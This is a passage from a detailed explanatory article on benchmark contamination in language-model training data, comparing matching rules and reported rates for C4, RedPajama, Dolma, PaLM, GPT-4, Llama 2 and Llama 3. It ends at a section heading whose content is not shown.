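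The lower figure is a better indicator of leaked answers, because the correct label depends on both parts of the pair. *Latxa* reports that a manual inspection of the matches in its Basque corpus found no copied labels.

### Why short texts match more often

Dodge and colleagues also searched for the target texts of five text-generation datasets. A target text is the output the dataset treats as correct.

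| Dataset | Target text | Matched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFU-short | Short summary of a Reddit post | 19,843 of 79,740 | 24.88% |
| XSum | One-sentence summary of a news article | 1,756 of 11,334 | 15.49% |
| AMR-to-text | Sentence that expresses a graph of its meaning | 143 of 1,371 | 10.43% |
| WikiBio | Biography based on a table of facts | 2,712 of 72,831 | 3.72% |
| TIFU-long | Longer summary of a Reddit post | 790 of 42,139 | 1.87% |

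The three datasets with the highest rates mostly have single-sentence targets, while the other two have longer ones. This partly explains the difference in rates, because a longer text has more places where a copy can differ. If each word of a copied text has a 99% chance of staying unchanged, an exact-match rule would find 90% of copied 10-word sentences (0.99¹⁰) but only 37% of copied 100-word passages (0.99¹⁰⁰).

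The other reason is coincidence, since two people are much more likely to write the same short sentence than the same paragraph. Coincidence doesn't explain the XSum matches, which are too specific. One is a summary of a match in which Grimsby came back from two goals down to beat Aldershot. C4 presumably contains the news page the summary came from.

Coincidence is a better explanation for MNLI. Annotators wrote the second sentence of each pair for the dataset, but 14.2% of these sentences are in C4, almost the same share as for the first sentences, which come from existing texts. Many are probably short everyday statements that somebody else also happened to write. QNLI's questions, also written by annotators, are rarer online. They tend to ask about particular people, places and events, which makes a chance match less likely. In RTE, the second sentence is usually the shorter one, and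 it matches nearly twice as often as the first. Some matches for CoLA and STS-B may also be coincidental, because CoLA's example sentences from linguistics and STS-B's photo captions are often short and generic.

A minimum length would exclude many such matches, but the C4 audit doesn't describe one. *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, removed documents that shared a paragraph with another collection of test texts. It considered only paragraphs longer than 13 tokens, to avoid false matches.

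### A search for copies of the datasets

The match rates for individual fields do not show whether C4 contains the benchmark examples together with their labels. Dodge and colleagues classify matches for the five writing tasks as label contamination because the target is the text the model has to produce. However, they searched for the target alone, so a match does not show that the source article or post appeared with it.

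They also searched for items from LAMA, a test of factual knowledge in which the model fills in a missing word. They put the correct word into each sentence before searching, so every match contains the answer. They found 4.6% of the items in one part of LAMA and 5.7% in another.

For classification tasks, the researchers looked for copies of whole datasets. They took phrases from the many GLUE and SuperGLUE test files that were easy to find on GitHub, searched for these phrases in the unfiltered crawl, and read the matching pages. None was a copy of a dataset, so they concluded that the crawl had no input-and-label contamination of standard classification benchmarks.

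Searching for selected phrases could miss a copied test file, but the field rates support the conclusion. A copied file would contain nearly all of a dataset's items, but no GLUE field except QNLI's Wikipedia sentences has a rate above 19%. C4's filters would also have damaged many such files, because they remove lines without closing punctuation, including lines that end in a label.

### Whole items in four corpora

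Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's In My Big Data?*, used a stricter rule on C4 and three other corpora. They counted an item as contaminated only if all its input fields occur in the same document. The fields can be in any order and any distance apart, because copies of a dataset use different layouts. They did not search for the labels, because these also vary between copies. An RTE label, for example, may be a word or a number.

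They left out tasks with a single input, such as CoLA and SST-2, reasoning that a film review can easily appear online by itself, but that two paired sentences in one document are more likely to come from a copy of the dataset. Their test sets came from PromptSource, a collection of prompts for 279 datasets. After they removed datasets that they could not download automatically and those without a test set or a second input, 82 remained.

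Besides C4, they searched three corpora:

- OSCAR, which has 476 billion tokens, also comes from Common Crawl.
- The Pile has 286 billion tokens from 22 selected sources, including Wikipedia and GitHub. The researchers behind *Infini-gram mini* (2025) later searched it again with a different rule.
- RedPajama, with about 1.02 trillion tokens, is an open reproduction of the data that Meta used to train LLaMA.

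The next table gives the rates for most of the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks and for two sets of pronoun puzzles. In WiC, a SuperGLUE task, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GLUE's diagnostic set has about 1,100 sentence pairs that experts wrote to test particular features of language.

| Test set | C4 | OSCAR | The Pile | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, in-domain half | 1.65% | 1.77% | 2.17% | 2.26% |
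| MNLI, cross-domain half | 1.73% | 1.91% | 2.11% | 2.17% |
| MRPC | 0.06% | 0.00% | 0.64% | 1.16% |
| QNLI | 0.13% | 0.04% | 1.48% | 1.21% |
| RTE | 0.20% | 0.17% | 0.13% | 67.47% |
| STS-B | 3.48% | 3.12% | 11.09% | 9.86% |
| WNLI | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.05% |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 1.99% | 1.45% | 5.07% | 6.16% |
| BoolQ | 0.00% | 3.05% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| CB | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.00% | 1.60% |
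| COPA | 0.60% | 1.00% | 1.20% | 100.00% |
| MultiRC | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ReCoRD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| WiC | 64.43% | 49.43% | 18.57% | 60.21% |
| Winograd, 273 puzzles | 29.30% | 30.40% | 32.23% | 58.24% |
| Winogrande | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Most of the rates are below 5%. Of the 82 test sets, 15 reach 5% in at least one corpus, and seven of those exceed 50% in RedPajama, although the paper's text gives eight. The 15 include some datasets twice, such as RTE, which belongs to both GLUE and SuperGLUE. Some of the other 67 also appear in the corpora, although the paper describes them as absent. MNLI has rates of about 2%, and XSum has a rate of 4.28% in RedPajama.

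Elazar and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on exact-match contamination, because the matched fields may be far apart and the label may be missing. The rates don't count items with small changes in wording, or questions that appear without their passage, even if the correct answer is next to the question. The zeros for MultiRC and ReCoRD, which have long passages, are therefore weak evidence that their text is absent from the corpora.

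### The same corpus under two rules

Both studies used the same release of C4, though they give slightly different sizes for it because they count tokens differently. The rates for six GLUE tasks are also consistent with test sets of the same size, so the results can be compared task by task. The table below gives the number of whole items found, calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | First field alone | Second field alone | Both in one document | Whole items |
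|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 18.3% | 18.6% | 3.48% | 48 |
| MNLI, cross-domain half | 15.2% | 14.2% | 1.73% | 170 |
| RTE | 6.0% | 10.8% | 0.20% | 6 |
| QNLI | 53.6% | 1.8% | 0.13% | 7 |
| MRPC | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.06% | 1 |
| WNLI | 4.8% | 2.1% | 0.00% | 0 |

The gap arises because the rule requires both fields of an item to occur in the same document, so the match rate cannot exceed the lower of the two field rates. For QNLI, 97 questions occur in C4, so at most 97 items could match, but only seven of those questions occur in the same document as their sentence. The published table lists QNLI twice without explanation, and the second entry, 0.09%, would correspond to five items.

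The rates for whole items are also far below their ceilings, at 19% of the ceiling for STS-B, 12% for MNLI, 7% for QNLI, 3% for RTE and 2% for MRPC. Most of the matches in the 2021 audit are therefore isolated sentences, which is consistent with the audit finding no copies of the datasets. The two studies used different search tools, and differences in how the tools treat punctuation may account for a small part of the gap.

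Some of the remaining matches may not come from copies of the dataset. If the two fields are identical, or one contains the other, a single sentence on a web page matches both. This could inflate the rates for STS-B and MNLI, where some pairs have very similar wording.

XSum shows a similar drop. C4 contains 15.49% of its summaries, but the rate is only 2.13% when all fields must match, which apparently means the article as well as the summary. Articles are long, so a small edit or a caption in the middle of the text can make a page with the original story fail the test.

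### Dataset copies in RedPajama and Dolma

RTE's rate is at most 0.20% in three of the corpora but 67.47% in RedPajama. COPA's rises from about 1% to 100%. Corpus size cannot explain these differences, since RedPajama is only about twice as large as OSCAR and MNLI's rates are nearly the same in both. Handcrafted items such as COPA's should also be rare outside copies of the dataset. RedPajama almost certainly contains a copy of COPA, and probably copies of part of RTE. GLUE's version of RTE combines the datasets of four annual competitions, so a corpus with files from only some of them would have an intermediate rate.

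*Dolma* analysed its own corpus with Elazar and colleagues' tool and found six test sets with a contamination rate of 100%, including COPA, the GLUE diagnostic set and the Winograd puzzles. WiC was above 90%. Many of the contaminated datasets were in Dolma's code subset, a likely source of such copies because public GitHub repositories often include benchmarks. *Dolma* excluded the contaminated datasets from its evaluations.

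RedPajama also contains GitHub code, which could explain its high rates, although the Pile includes GitHub too and its rate for RTE is only 0.13%. The rates must therefore depend on which repositories and file types the builders kept. The 2021 audit could find the test files on GitHub but not in C4 because C4's builders used a filtered web crawl and did not collect code separately.

Comparing WNLI with the Winograd puzzles also points to copying. Both use the same kind of puzzle, but WNLI's test items came from a set that the puzzles' creators shared privately with GLUE's makers. The rates for the public puzzles range from 29% to 58%, while WNLI's is zero in three corpora and 2.05% (three items) in RedPajama.

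### Dictionary pages and the WiC task

WiC's high rates have a different explanation, at least in part. *WiC* (2018) draws its sentences from usage examples in the dictionaries WordNet and Wiktionary and in VerbNet, a database of verbs. A dictionary page often lists several examples for the same word, so both sentences of an item can appear in one document even if nobody copied the dataset. This would also fit the lower rate in the Pile, whose builders selected particular sources instead of filtering a general web crawl.

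Such a page can still reveal the answer, because dictionaries group examples by meaning and the WiC task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two examples. *WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021) reports that looking up the sentences in WordNet identifies both meanings for about half of the items. Guessing at random on the rest gives 76.1% accuracy on the test set, compared with 72.1% for the best system at the time. The match is still input-only by the usual definition, because the page does not state the label.

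### Near matches

In the Winograd puzzles, by contrast, an exact copy doesn't reveal the answer. For "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", the task is to determine whether "he" refers to the man or the son. A web page with the same sentence leaves the pronoun just as ambiguous. But a sentence such as "Tom couldn't lift Melissa because she was so heavy" makes clear that the heavy person is the one being lifted. An exact search finds only the copy, even though the variant is the sentence that would help a model answer.

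Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, searched the training data of two earlier language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for both kinds of match. They looked for sentences with the puzzle's two main verb phrases close together and in the same order, then ranked the results with a standard search-engine relevance score. Many of the exact copies were in texts that quoted a puzzle while discussing the challenge. Such quotations may account for part of the 29% to 58% in Elazar and colleagues' table.

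BERT solved 79.2% of the 53 puzzles with a related training sentence and 69.5% of the other 220. RoBERTa, which had more training data, solved 91.7% of the 252 puzzles with a related sentence and 85.7% of the other 21. When Emami and colleagues raised the required relevance score until many of the matches were exact copies, RoBERTa did 2.6 points worse on the matched puzzles than on the others. They took this as a sign that the models benefit more from similar sentences than from memorised copies. The evidence is limited, since one answer changes RoBERTa's score on the 21 unmatched puzzles by almost five points. The researchers also acknowledge that the puzzles with related sentences may be easier.

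Newer tools can search for such variants in much larger corpora. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) describe a search that allows for replaced, added and missing words and takes less than 0.3 seconds on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. They report that it finds contaminated benchmark items that exact searches miss. However, it requires a similarity threshold, and a low one would produce false matches. For example, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62 on a scale where identical phrases score 1.

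## The reports on PaLM, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3

Between 2022 and 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta published contamination rates for PaLM, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, whose training data outsiders cannot search. Each report used a different matching rule. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the rates describe older training data, but researchers still quote some of them.

| Model | Training data | What has to match | When the rule flags an item | Benchmarks with a rate |
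|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | 780 billion tokens | 8-grams | At least 70% of the item's 8-grams match | 10 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Not disclosed | Strings of 50 characters | Any of three random strings matches | 6, plus 34 exams |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 2 trillion tokens | Runs of 10 or more tokens, with up to four mismatches | Cut-offs at 20% and 80% of the item's tokens | 2 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | About 15 trillion tokens | Runs of 8 tokens | The share of matched tokens reaches a threshold chosen for each benchmark | 15 |

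### PaLM and the 70% threshold

PaLM is a Google model whose largest version has 540 billion parameters. The GPT-3 audit flagged an item if it had one matching run, but Google's researchers flagged an item only if at least 70% of its 8-grams occurred somewhere in the training data. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes this as an improvement on the earlier method.

Sources differ on the length of the match in PaLM's rule. An appendix table in the study by Singh and colleagues lists 13 tokens. The study's main text gives 8, as do Touvron and colleagues, *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, and *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The table also gives PaLM's largest version 405 billion parameters instead of 540 billion, so the 13 is probably also a mistake.

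The 70% threshold makes the rule strict, because a single changed word can break eight 8-grams. If a web page contains a whole 30-word item with one word changed near the middle, only 15 of the item's 23 8-grams still match (65%), and the rule doesn't flag it. Longer items can have more changed words and still be flagged. A 100-word item has 93 8-grams and stays above the threshold with three changed words spread across it (74%), but not with four (66%). Jiang and colleagues tried several published rules as filters for training data but left out PaLM's because it would have removed very few documents.

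Singh and colleagues list ten benchmarks for which Google reported results: TriviaQA, LAMBADA, SQuAD2, CB, ReCoRD, both parts of ARC, two versions of the Winograd puzzles, and WebQuestions, a set of factual questions. MMLU, DROP and HellaSwag are not among the ten. Singh and colleagues put the flagged shares between 20% and 85%, while *SciLitLLM* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to scientific literature, gives a range of 20% to 75%.

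According to Touvron and colleagues, Google's researchers also argued that passages copied from the web are unlikely to give a model an unfair advantage on benchmarks such as BoolQ. The 70% threshold doesn't filter out matches with these passages if the search covers the whole item, because the passage makes up most of a BoolQ item.

### GPT-4 and the 50-character strings

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not give the size of the training data. It describes the data only as a mix of publicly available text, such as internet data, and text licensed from other companies. The search for test items had three steps:

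1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the test items and the training data, so that only letters and digits remain.
2. Pick three strings of 50 characters at random from each test item, or use the whole item if it is shorter than that.
3. Flag the item if any of the three strings occurs in a training document.

Fifty characters without spaces are roughly ten English words. The search used only the question, the passage or similar text. It ignored the answer and, in some cases, the multiple-choice options, so a flagged item does not show that the answer was in the training data. OpenAI acknowledges that these omissions may produce more false positives, and that the search can miss a real match if the wording differs slightly.

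Because the strings are chosen at random, the same item can be flagged in one run and missed in the next. If a share q of an item's possible 50-character strings occurs in the training data, the chance of flagging the item is 1 − (1 − q)³. That is 27% if a tenth of the strings occur there and 88% if half do. An average DROP passage has almost 900 possible strings. If it shares only one 13-word run with the training data, about a dozen of those strings match, and the chance of flagging the item is around 4%, whereas the GPT-3 rule would always flag it.

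The table below gives the rates for the academic benchmarks. In HumanEval, a model writes short Python functions, and GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems. The DROP scores are F1 scores on the sample of 1,000 questions.

| Benchmark | Flagged share | Items searched | Score, all items | Score, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 25% | All | 67.0 | 65.6 |
| DROP | About 21% | 1,000 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
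| ARC, harder part | About 3.4% | 1,000 | 96.3 | Not given |
| GSM8K | About 1% | 1,000 | 92.0 | Not given |
| Winogrande | About 0.9% | 1,000 | 87.5 | Not given |
| MMLU | About 0.6% | 1,000 | 86.4 | Not given |

All the rates except HumanEval's are estimates from random samples. The MMLU figure corresponds to about six questions out of 1,000, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 1.3%. For DROP, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, or more if many of the sampled questions share passages.

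*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports a flagged share of 93% for DROP. Sampling error can't explain the fall to 21% in the GPT-4 report. The use of random strings can't explain it alone either, because any string from a passage that the corpus contains in full would match. OpenAI may have searched for DROP's questions and not its passages, which would fit the description of the method, "question, context, or equivalent data". It may also have removed many of the passages before training. The report says that the validation set of HellaSwag was "explicitly masked out", so the company removed at least one set of test items. It tested GPT-4 on a private set of HellaSwag items instead and didn't search for those.

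Likewise, the low rate for MMLU could mean either that few of the questions were on the pages OpenAI collected or that the company had filtered them out.

### Training on related questions

A low contamination rate for a test set doesn't rule out training on very similar questions. GPT-4's rate of about 1% for GSM8K covers only the test questions. OpenAI deliberately added part of the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder maths problems, to GPT-4's pretraining data. It therefore recommends treating the GSM8K score of 92.0% as between a normal test result and the result of a model tuned for the benchmark.

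Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that adding the training sets of GSM8K and MATH to the final phase of pretraining improved an 8-billion-parameter model's performance by 24.0% on GSM8K's validation questions and by 6.4% on MATH's. A 405-billion-parameter model barely improved. Meta left the training sets of common benchmarks out of this phase for the models it released.

Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, also entered GPT-4's training data by accident, and OpenAI excluded the benchmark from its results. The company did not check for contamination in the data from the later training phase, in which people rated the model's answers. It argued that this dataset was far smaller and unlikely to contain any particular question. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* criticises this omission.

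### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI applied the rule to 34 professional exams, school exams and programming contests. The rates range from 0% for the US bar exam to 100% for the writing part of the Graduate Record Examination, which had only two essay prompts. The search flagged 39% of the law school admission test (LSAT). Among the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary-school pupils take, it flagged 73% of the US history exam and 92% of the English literature exam. The literature exam prints extracts from published poems and fiction, so its rate may be high for the same reason as SQuAD's, that the passages were online long before the test.

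A contamination rate of 0% applies only to the questions that were checked. OpenAI reports 0% for Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Zhang and colleagues dispute that GPT-4's result there was free of contamination. They cite an outside test in which GPT-4 solved all ten of the problems it was given from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. This suggests that the model had memorised old problems, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, because OpenAI used ten recent contests. GPT-4's rating in those was below the 5th percentile.

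### Llama 2 and the cut-offs at 20% and 80%

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 after training it on 2 trillion tokens from public sources. Touvron and colleagues thought the GPT-3 rule could not show how much of an item was in the training data and did not account for the format in which a model receives the item during a test. They therefore wrote each item out in its test format, split it into tokens and searched the training data for those tokens.

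The researchers looked for every run of at least 10 tokens that an item shared with the training data. They allowed up to four mismatched tokens in a run, but not among its first 10 tokens or at its end. An item's contamination percentage is the share of its tokens in such runs. The search took about seven hours on an estimated 1,500 processor cores.

Singh and colleagues point out that the mismatch allowance covers replaced tokens but not added or missing ones. It would not cover the stray footnote digit in the lighthouse example, because Llama 2 treats every digit as a separate token. The digit therefore adds a token and shifts everything after it.

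Touvron and colleagues then sorted the items into four groups:

- "Clean" items have less than 20% matched tokens.
- "Not clean" items have 20% or more.
- "Not dirty" items have less than 80%.
- "Dirty" items have 80% or more.

The groups overlap. An item with 50% matched tokens is both "not clean" and "not dirty".

A high percentage can also come from many short matches in unrelated documents, in which case the model never saw the whole item. To reduce this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis with minimum match lengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens. Suppose an item of 100 tokens has one matching run of 55 tokens and another of 30. With a minimum of 10, both runs count, so 85% of the item matches and it is "dirty". With a minimum of 40, only the longer run counts, and the figure falls to 55%.

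For each benchmark where contamination seemed to raise scores, the researchers published results for the largest minimum match length at which they still saw the effect. This was 40 tokens for HellaSwag and 50 for MMLU. The MMLU rates therefore exclude matches shorter than 50 tokens, or roughly 35 to 40 words, and questions shorter than that cannot be flagged at all. With a minimum of 10 tokens, the rates would have been at least as high and probably higher.

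### How to read the Llama 2 table

The next table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The second column, the share of all items, is calculated from the published counts.

| Benchmark and group | Share of all items | Average contamination | Items | Score | Expected score | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, clean | 73.6% | 0% | 7,391 | 80.0 | 82.5 | −5.73 |
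| HellaSwag, not clean | 26.4% | 67.5% | 2,651 | 89.5 | 82.4 | 9.56 |
| HellaSwag, not dirty | 91.6% | 11.5% | 9,194 | 81.6 | 82.5 | −2.27 |
| HellaSwag, dirty | 8.4% | 86.1% | 848 | 92.2 | 82.5 | 7.42 |
| MMLU humanities, clean | 84.9% | 0.05% | 3,996 | 62.2 | 65.3 | −4.08 |
| MMLU humanities, not clean | 15.1% | 85.12% | 709 | 82.7 | 65.3 | 9.71 |
| MMLU humanities, not dirty | 88.9% | 2.73% | 4,185 | 62.7 | 65.3 | −3.50 |
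| MMLU humanities, dirty | 11.1% | 94.5% | 520 | 85.8 | 65.3 | 9.80 |
| All of MMLU, clean | 84.5% | 0.02% | 11,862 | 68.0 | 68.9 | −2.00 |
| All of MMLU, not clean | 15.5% | 84.7% | 2,180 | 73.5 | 68.9 | 4.64 |
| All of MMLU, not dirty | 89.1% | 3.18% | 12,506 | 67.7 | 68.9 | −2.75 |
| All of MMLU, dirty | 10.9% | 94.4% | 1,536 | 78.2 | 68.9 | 7.87 |

"Average contamination" is the mean percentage of matched tokens among the items in one group. The "dirty" group of MMLU averages 94.4% because it includes only items in which at least 80% of tokens are matched. This average doesn't depend on the number of items in the group, so it doesn't measure how much of MMLU is contaminated.

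"Score" is the model's average on the group, and "expected score" is its average on random samples of the same size, which is practically its score on the whole benchmark. Z is the difference between the two, divided by the standard deviation of those samples' scores. For a random sample of 1,536 MMLU questions, the standard deviation is about 1.2 percentage points. The "dirty" group's score is 9.3 points higher than expected, or almost eight standard deviations.

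Touvron and colleagues concluded that contamination had affected a benchmark only if Z was above 2 or below −2 for all four groups. They expected the "clean" items to score lower than the rest and the "dirty" ones to score higher, and they required both differences. MMLU as a whole barely qualifies, with a Z of −2.00 for its "clean" group.

### Where the 11% and 16% for MMLU come from

The Llama 2 paper doesn't state an overall contamination rate for MMLU, but a rate for each cut-off can be calculated from its counts. Of the benchmark's 14,042 questions (11,862 + 2,180), 2,180 (15.5%) are "not clean" and 1,536 (10.9%) are "dirty".

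Later papers usually round these shares to 16% and 11%. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* gives the larger share as "over 16%", which is slightly more than the counts support. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) uses the same phrase.

*CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) makes a more serious mistake. It puts the contamination of MMLU at 94.4% and that of its humanities part at 94.5%, but these are the averages within the "dirty" groups. The average over all MMLU questions, weighted by group size, is about 13%. On the same page, it gives GPT-3 a "dirty" rate of 89.9% for PIQA, but this is GPT-3's score on the flagged items, which made up 28.6% of the benchmark.

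The model's score on the 644 questions between the two cut-offs, which have no row of their own, can also be calculated from the counts. It is about 62%, compared with 68.0% on the "clean" questions and 78.2% on the "dirty" ones. On MMLU as a whole, only a nearly complete match goes with a higher score. On HellaSwag, by contrast, the model scores about 88% on the 1,803 items between the cut-offs, much closer to its score on the "dirty" items than to its score on the "clean" ones.

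Most of the effect on MMLU comes from the humanities. In the other subjects, the model scores about 69% on the "not clean" questions and about 71% on the "clean" ones, so the "not clean" questions don't show the expected advantage. The humanities group includes questions on law and moral judgement, and history questions that quote long historical documents. These documents are often on the web and long enough to reach 50 tokens. If the history questions are also easier than the rest, the gap between 85.8% and 62.2% may have little to do with memorised answers. This can't be checked from the published results, which don't separate the subjects.

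Other researchers have adopted the cut-offs. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing training datasets, used them to test a 7-billion-parameter model trained on an open corpus. For most tasks, including MMLU, the model's scores on the whole benchmark and on the "clean" items were similar. *Infini-gram mini* also uses cut-offs of 20% and 80%, but counts matching 50-character strings instead of tokens, so its "dirty" items are not equivalent to those in the Llama 2 paper.

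### Llama 3 and a threshold for each benchmark

Llama 3's training data has about 15 trillion tokens, more than seven times as many as Llama 2's. Meta returned to short matches for this model, as Singh and colleagues recommended in their study. It searched each item for runs of eight tokens that occur at least once in the training data, and flagged the item if the share of its tokens in such runs reached a threshold.

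The threshold varies by benchmark, and Meta chose it after seeing the scores. For each benchmark, Meta tried different values and selected the one with the largest significant estimated performance gain across three model sizes. The published table lists the share of each benchmark that was flagged and the estimated gains, but not the thresholds.

| Benchmark | Flagged share | Gain, 8B | Gain, 70B | Gain, 405B |
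|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 99% | 2.4 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| AGIEval | 98% | 8.5 | 19.9 | 16.3 |
| BoolQ | 96% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| WorldSense | 73% | −3.1 | −0.4 | 3.9 |
| SIQA | 63% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
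| CommonsenseQA | 30% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 21% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Winogrande | 6% | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| MATH | 1% | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| SQuAD | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gains are in percentage points, and the column headings give model size in billions of parameters. AGIEval consists of questions from exams written for people, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of difficult tasks from BIG-bench. SIQA and CommonsenseQA test everyday knowledge, and WorldSense uses artificial examples to test reasoning.

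The share of flagged items is a poor guide to the effect on scores. For HellaSwag, the rule flags 85% of the items and the gain is more than 14 points, which means that the models scored about 17 points higher on the flagged items than on the clean ones. For Natural Questions, the rule flags more than half of the items, but the gain for the largest model is less than one point.

SQuAD's text could have been in the training data despite the reported rate of 0%. Meta reports that low thresholds flagged a large part of SQuAD and MATH but showed no gain. The procedure selects the threshold with the largest gain, which for SQuAD was apparently one that no item reached. Meta suggests that either contamination doesn't help with these benchmarks or longer matches would give a better estimate. For SQuAD, the first explanation would fit OpenAI's argument that matching passages do little harm.

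Meta gives no figures for MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, or the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. Even with high thresholds, the rule flagged so many questions that too few clean ones remained for a useful comparison. Exam questions are full of stock phrases such as "which of the following is the most likely", and most such phrases will occur somewhere in 15 trillion tokens. DROP and RACE have no figures either. Meta left out every benchmark without a significant result, for example because the clean or the flagged group was too small.

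A blank in this table is therefore different from an omission in the Llama 2 paper, which leaves out benchmarks whose scores showed too little evidence of an effect. A benchmark missing from that paper's results may have had many matches or none. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* objects that Llama 2's developers published statistics for only two of more than 20 benchmarks.

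### What the developers concluded about scores

According to *SciLitLLM*, Google concluded that contamination had not meaningfully inflated PaLM's results. Singh and colleagues calculate gains between −0.6 and 4.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter version, and between −5.8 and 3.5 points for the largest one. Larger models generally memorise more, so if memorised answers had raised scores much, the largest model should have gained the most. This evidence is still weak, because the clean items may have been easier or harder than the others.

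OpenAI similarly concluded that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's reported results. Its table splits many exams into multiple-choice and written parts. Without the flagged questions, the score was higher in 15 parts and lower in 17. Some differences were large. GPT-4 answered 83.6% of the clean LSAT questions correctly but only 64.1% of the flagged ones, the reverse of what memorisation would produce. In the multiple-choice part of the English literature exam, it scored 72.7% on all questions and 60.0% on the clean ones, but only ten questions were clean. As a precaution, OpenAI reported the lower of each exam's scores with and without the flagged questions.

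HumanEval is the only academic benchmark on which GPT-4's score visibly drops, by 1.4 points, when the flagged problems are removed. Judging from the scores, GPT-4 solved about 71% of the flagged problems and 66% of the others. Since the benchmark has only 164 problems, this difference is small enough to be due to chance or to differences in difficulty.

For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues found sufficient evidence of an effect from contamination only for HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU, plus a small effect on the 70-billion-parameter model's overall MMLU score. They thought this model had benefited more than the 7-billion-parameter version. Their estimates support this for the humanities questions, where the larger model gained 3.1 points and the smaller one 2.1, but on HellaSwag the smaller model gained slightly more, at 2.8 points compared with 2.5.

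Jiang and colleagues tested whether comparing Llama 2's four groups can detect known contamination. They trained a small model of 124 million parameters from scratch, once on an ordinary corpus and once on the same corpus plus all of SQuAD's validation questions and answers. The added data raised the F1 score from 9.1 to 11.5. Yet the contaminated model scored lower on the "dirty" items (10.2) than on the "not dirty" ones (11.4), so the comparison did not reveal the contamination.

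The groups have the same sizes for both models, so the researchers apparently sorted the items by their overlap with the original corpus. A search of the contaminated corpus would have found every item and left no clean group for comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the rule itself would have missed the leak. But it does show that a benchmark can be contaminated even when scores are similar across the groups, for example if the search misses some of the leaked copies.

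Meta was less reassuring about Llama 3 than the other developers were about their models. It found that contamination had a large impact on some benchmarks and none on others, and called the best way to analyse contamination an open question. However, its procedure favours large estimates because it picks the threshold with the largest significant gain.

The largest gains also depend on very small clean groups. On BIG-Bench Hard, the 405-billion-parameter model scored 85.9% overall, so a gain of 41 points implies a score of about 45% on the clean 5% of items. Those items may come mainly from a few unusually hard tasks. For QuAC, where only 1% of the items are clean, the gain rises from 2.4 to 11.0 points and then falls to 6.4 as the models get larger. The results for HellaSwag and PIQA are more reliable, because more of the items are clean and the gains are nearly the same for all three models,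 but these gains may still arise because the clean items are harder.

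## Searches of the public web and of Common Crawl

When a model's training data is not public, outsiders can check whether test items appear on the web pages that developers draw on. Two studies did this without focusing on one model's data. In *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guo and colleagues used Bing to search the web as it stood in 2023. For *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues built an index of 46 terabytes of text.

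### Searching with Bing

Li and colleagues tested six multiple-choice benchmarks. Five are in English: MMLU, the harder part of ARC, HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and Winogrande. The sixth, C-Eval, consists of Chinese exam questions. The search had four steps:

1. Turn each item into a statement by putting the correct answer into the question's blank, or after the question if there is no blank. Leave out the wrong options.
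2. Search for the statement with Bing.
3. Compare the statement with the text of the pages that Bing returns, and keep the item if the overlap score is above 0.75.
4. Look up the page's address in Common Crawl's index, and flag the item only if the address is there.

The overlap score is the recall part of METEOR, a measure of machine translation quality. It is roughly the share of the statement's words that also occur on the page, counting different forms of the same word as matches. Li and colleagues set it to penalise words in the wrong order and to compare the statement with a stretch of text at most twice as long. A page with a few added words can therefore still match, though an exact search would miss it. An appendix gives the threshold as 0.8 instead of 0.75.

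Looking up addresses made the study affordable. The researchers needed 2.5 terabytes of disk space instead of enough to store the whole archive, and they paid Bing about $110 for the MMLU queries, including trial runs. But an address in the index doesn't prove that Common Crawl saved the matching text, since the page may have changed between the crawl and the search. Bing also limits the length of queries, so the method can't handle benchmarks with long passages, such as SQuAD and DROP.

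Including the answer in the query favours pages that contain it. One of the study's examples is an 18-word statement, with 11 words from the question and seven from the answer. A page with only the question would match about 61% of the words, too few for the item to be flagged. The method can detect input-only contamination only when the answer is short compared with the question, so it probably underestimates how common this contamination is.

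### Rates for the six benchmarks

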